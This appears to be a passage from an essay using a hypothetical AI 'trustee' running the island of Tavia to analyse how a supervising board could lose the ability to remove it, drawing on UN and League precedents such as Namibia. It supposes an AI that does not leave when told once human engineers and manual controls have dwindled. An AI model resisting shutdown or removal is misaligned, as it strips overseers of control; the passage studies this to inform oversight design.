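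Inspectors can check whether a person can still work the circuit breakers by hand, where the backup computers are and who has the keys to the pumping station, but not whether the trustee means well. Physical inspection of this kind works for centrifuges. In year ten, however, it may only confirm that the manual controls are gone.

Because of the ten-year limit, the board does not have to prove that the trustee did anything wrong, as the UN had to with South Africa. The limit does not disconnect the trustee, but foreign banks can stop accepting its instructions, and other governments can refuse to deal with it, as the International Court asked them to do over Namibia. These measures work only if the trustee needs banks and foreign governments.

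Much then depends on whether anyone else can run the island. Suppose that 200 engineers could operate the grid by hand when the trustee took over, and that 100 are needed. If 15% of them leave or retire each year and nobody trains replacements, about 104 remain after four years and 89 after five. The board gains the right to dismiss the trustee in year ten, but by then it has been unable to do without the trustee for five years, and dismissal would cause blackouts. An inspector who counted the engineers in year three, while there were still enough of them, would have helped Tavia more than anything the board can do in year ten.

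The board could turn the trustee off if it had kept enough engineers and a cut-off switch that the trustee could not reach. It would then have force of its own, unlike the League and the UN. If Tavia's electricity came by cable from a neighbour, the neighbour could threaten to cut the supply, and the trustee might give in. That would be a forced exit with others' help, as in Namibia, but the neighbour might have its own plans for the port.

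If the trustee's developers had succeeded in training it to leave when told, it would have left in year ten, and the reports, petitions and inspections would have seemed to work perfectly. If the training had failed, and the board had no way to switch the trustee off and no neighbour to help remove it, the board could still publish a critical report every year, perhaps with the trustee's help, but it could not make the trustee leave.
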